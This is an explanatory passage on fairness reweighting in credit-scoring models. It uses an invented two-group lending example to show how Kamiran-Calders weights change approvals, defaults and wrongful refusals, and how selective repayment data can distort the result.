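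A lender using a model that predicts repayment can mistakenly refuse someone who would have repaid or approve someone who defaults. Shekhar and colleagues slightly improved worst-group accuracy on the German Credit data, but accuracy combines both kinds of mistake, so it is unclear whether the group got more loans or had fewer defaults.

An invented example shows what a lender would need to count. It has 9,000 applicants in group A and 1,000 in group B, whose true chances of repaying are as follows:

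| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,800 | 460 |
| 86% | 500 | 100 |
| 80% | 1,200 | 190 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 |

In group A, 90% would repay, and in group B, 80% would. The lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 85%. If the model can distinguish the groups, Kamiran-Calders weights have the same effect as raising the cutoff to 86.3% for group A and lowering it to 73.7% for group B.

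| Outcome | Group A, no weights | Group A, weights | Group B, no weights | Group B, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 7,300 | 6,800 | 560 | 750 |
| Approved but default | 410 | 340 | 37 | 75 |
| Refused but would have repaid | 1,210 | 1,640 | 277 | 125 |

The weights reduce the gap in approval rates from 25 percentage points to less than 1. In group B, 152 more people get a loan they repay, and 38 more get one they don't, which can leave them worse off than being refused. In group A, the lender turns away 430 more people who would have repaid. If the repayment records are accurate, the lender is now refusing people with an 86% chance of repaying while approving others with an 80% chance. If group B's past defaults partly reflect worse loan terms, its members are more likely to repay on equal terms than the records indicate, which strengthens the case for the weights.

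Real lenders have less information than this, because they see repayment only for people they approved. Reweighting can then disadvantage the group that faced the stricter standard. Suppose a lender used to approve only the safest applicants from group B, so that 95% of its 1,000 borrowers from that group repaid, compared with 90% of 9,000 borrowers from group A. Group B appears to have the higher repayment rate, so Kamiran-Calders weights lower its members' predicted chances of repaying. A new applicant from group B with a 90% chance of repaying would get a prediction of about 82% and be refused.

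Under US credit rules, a lender often has to estimate applicants' race before it can compute race-based weights or check their effect. To learn how applicants it would normally refuse would repay, the lender would have to approve a random sample of them and record their repayments.
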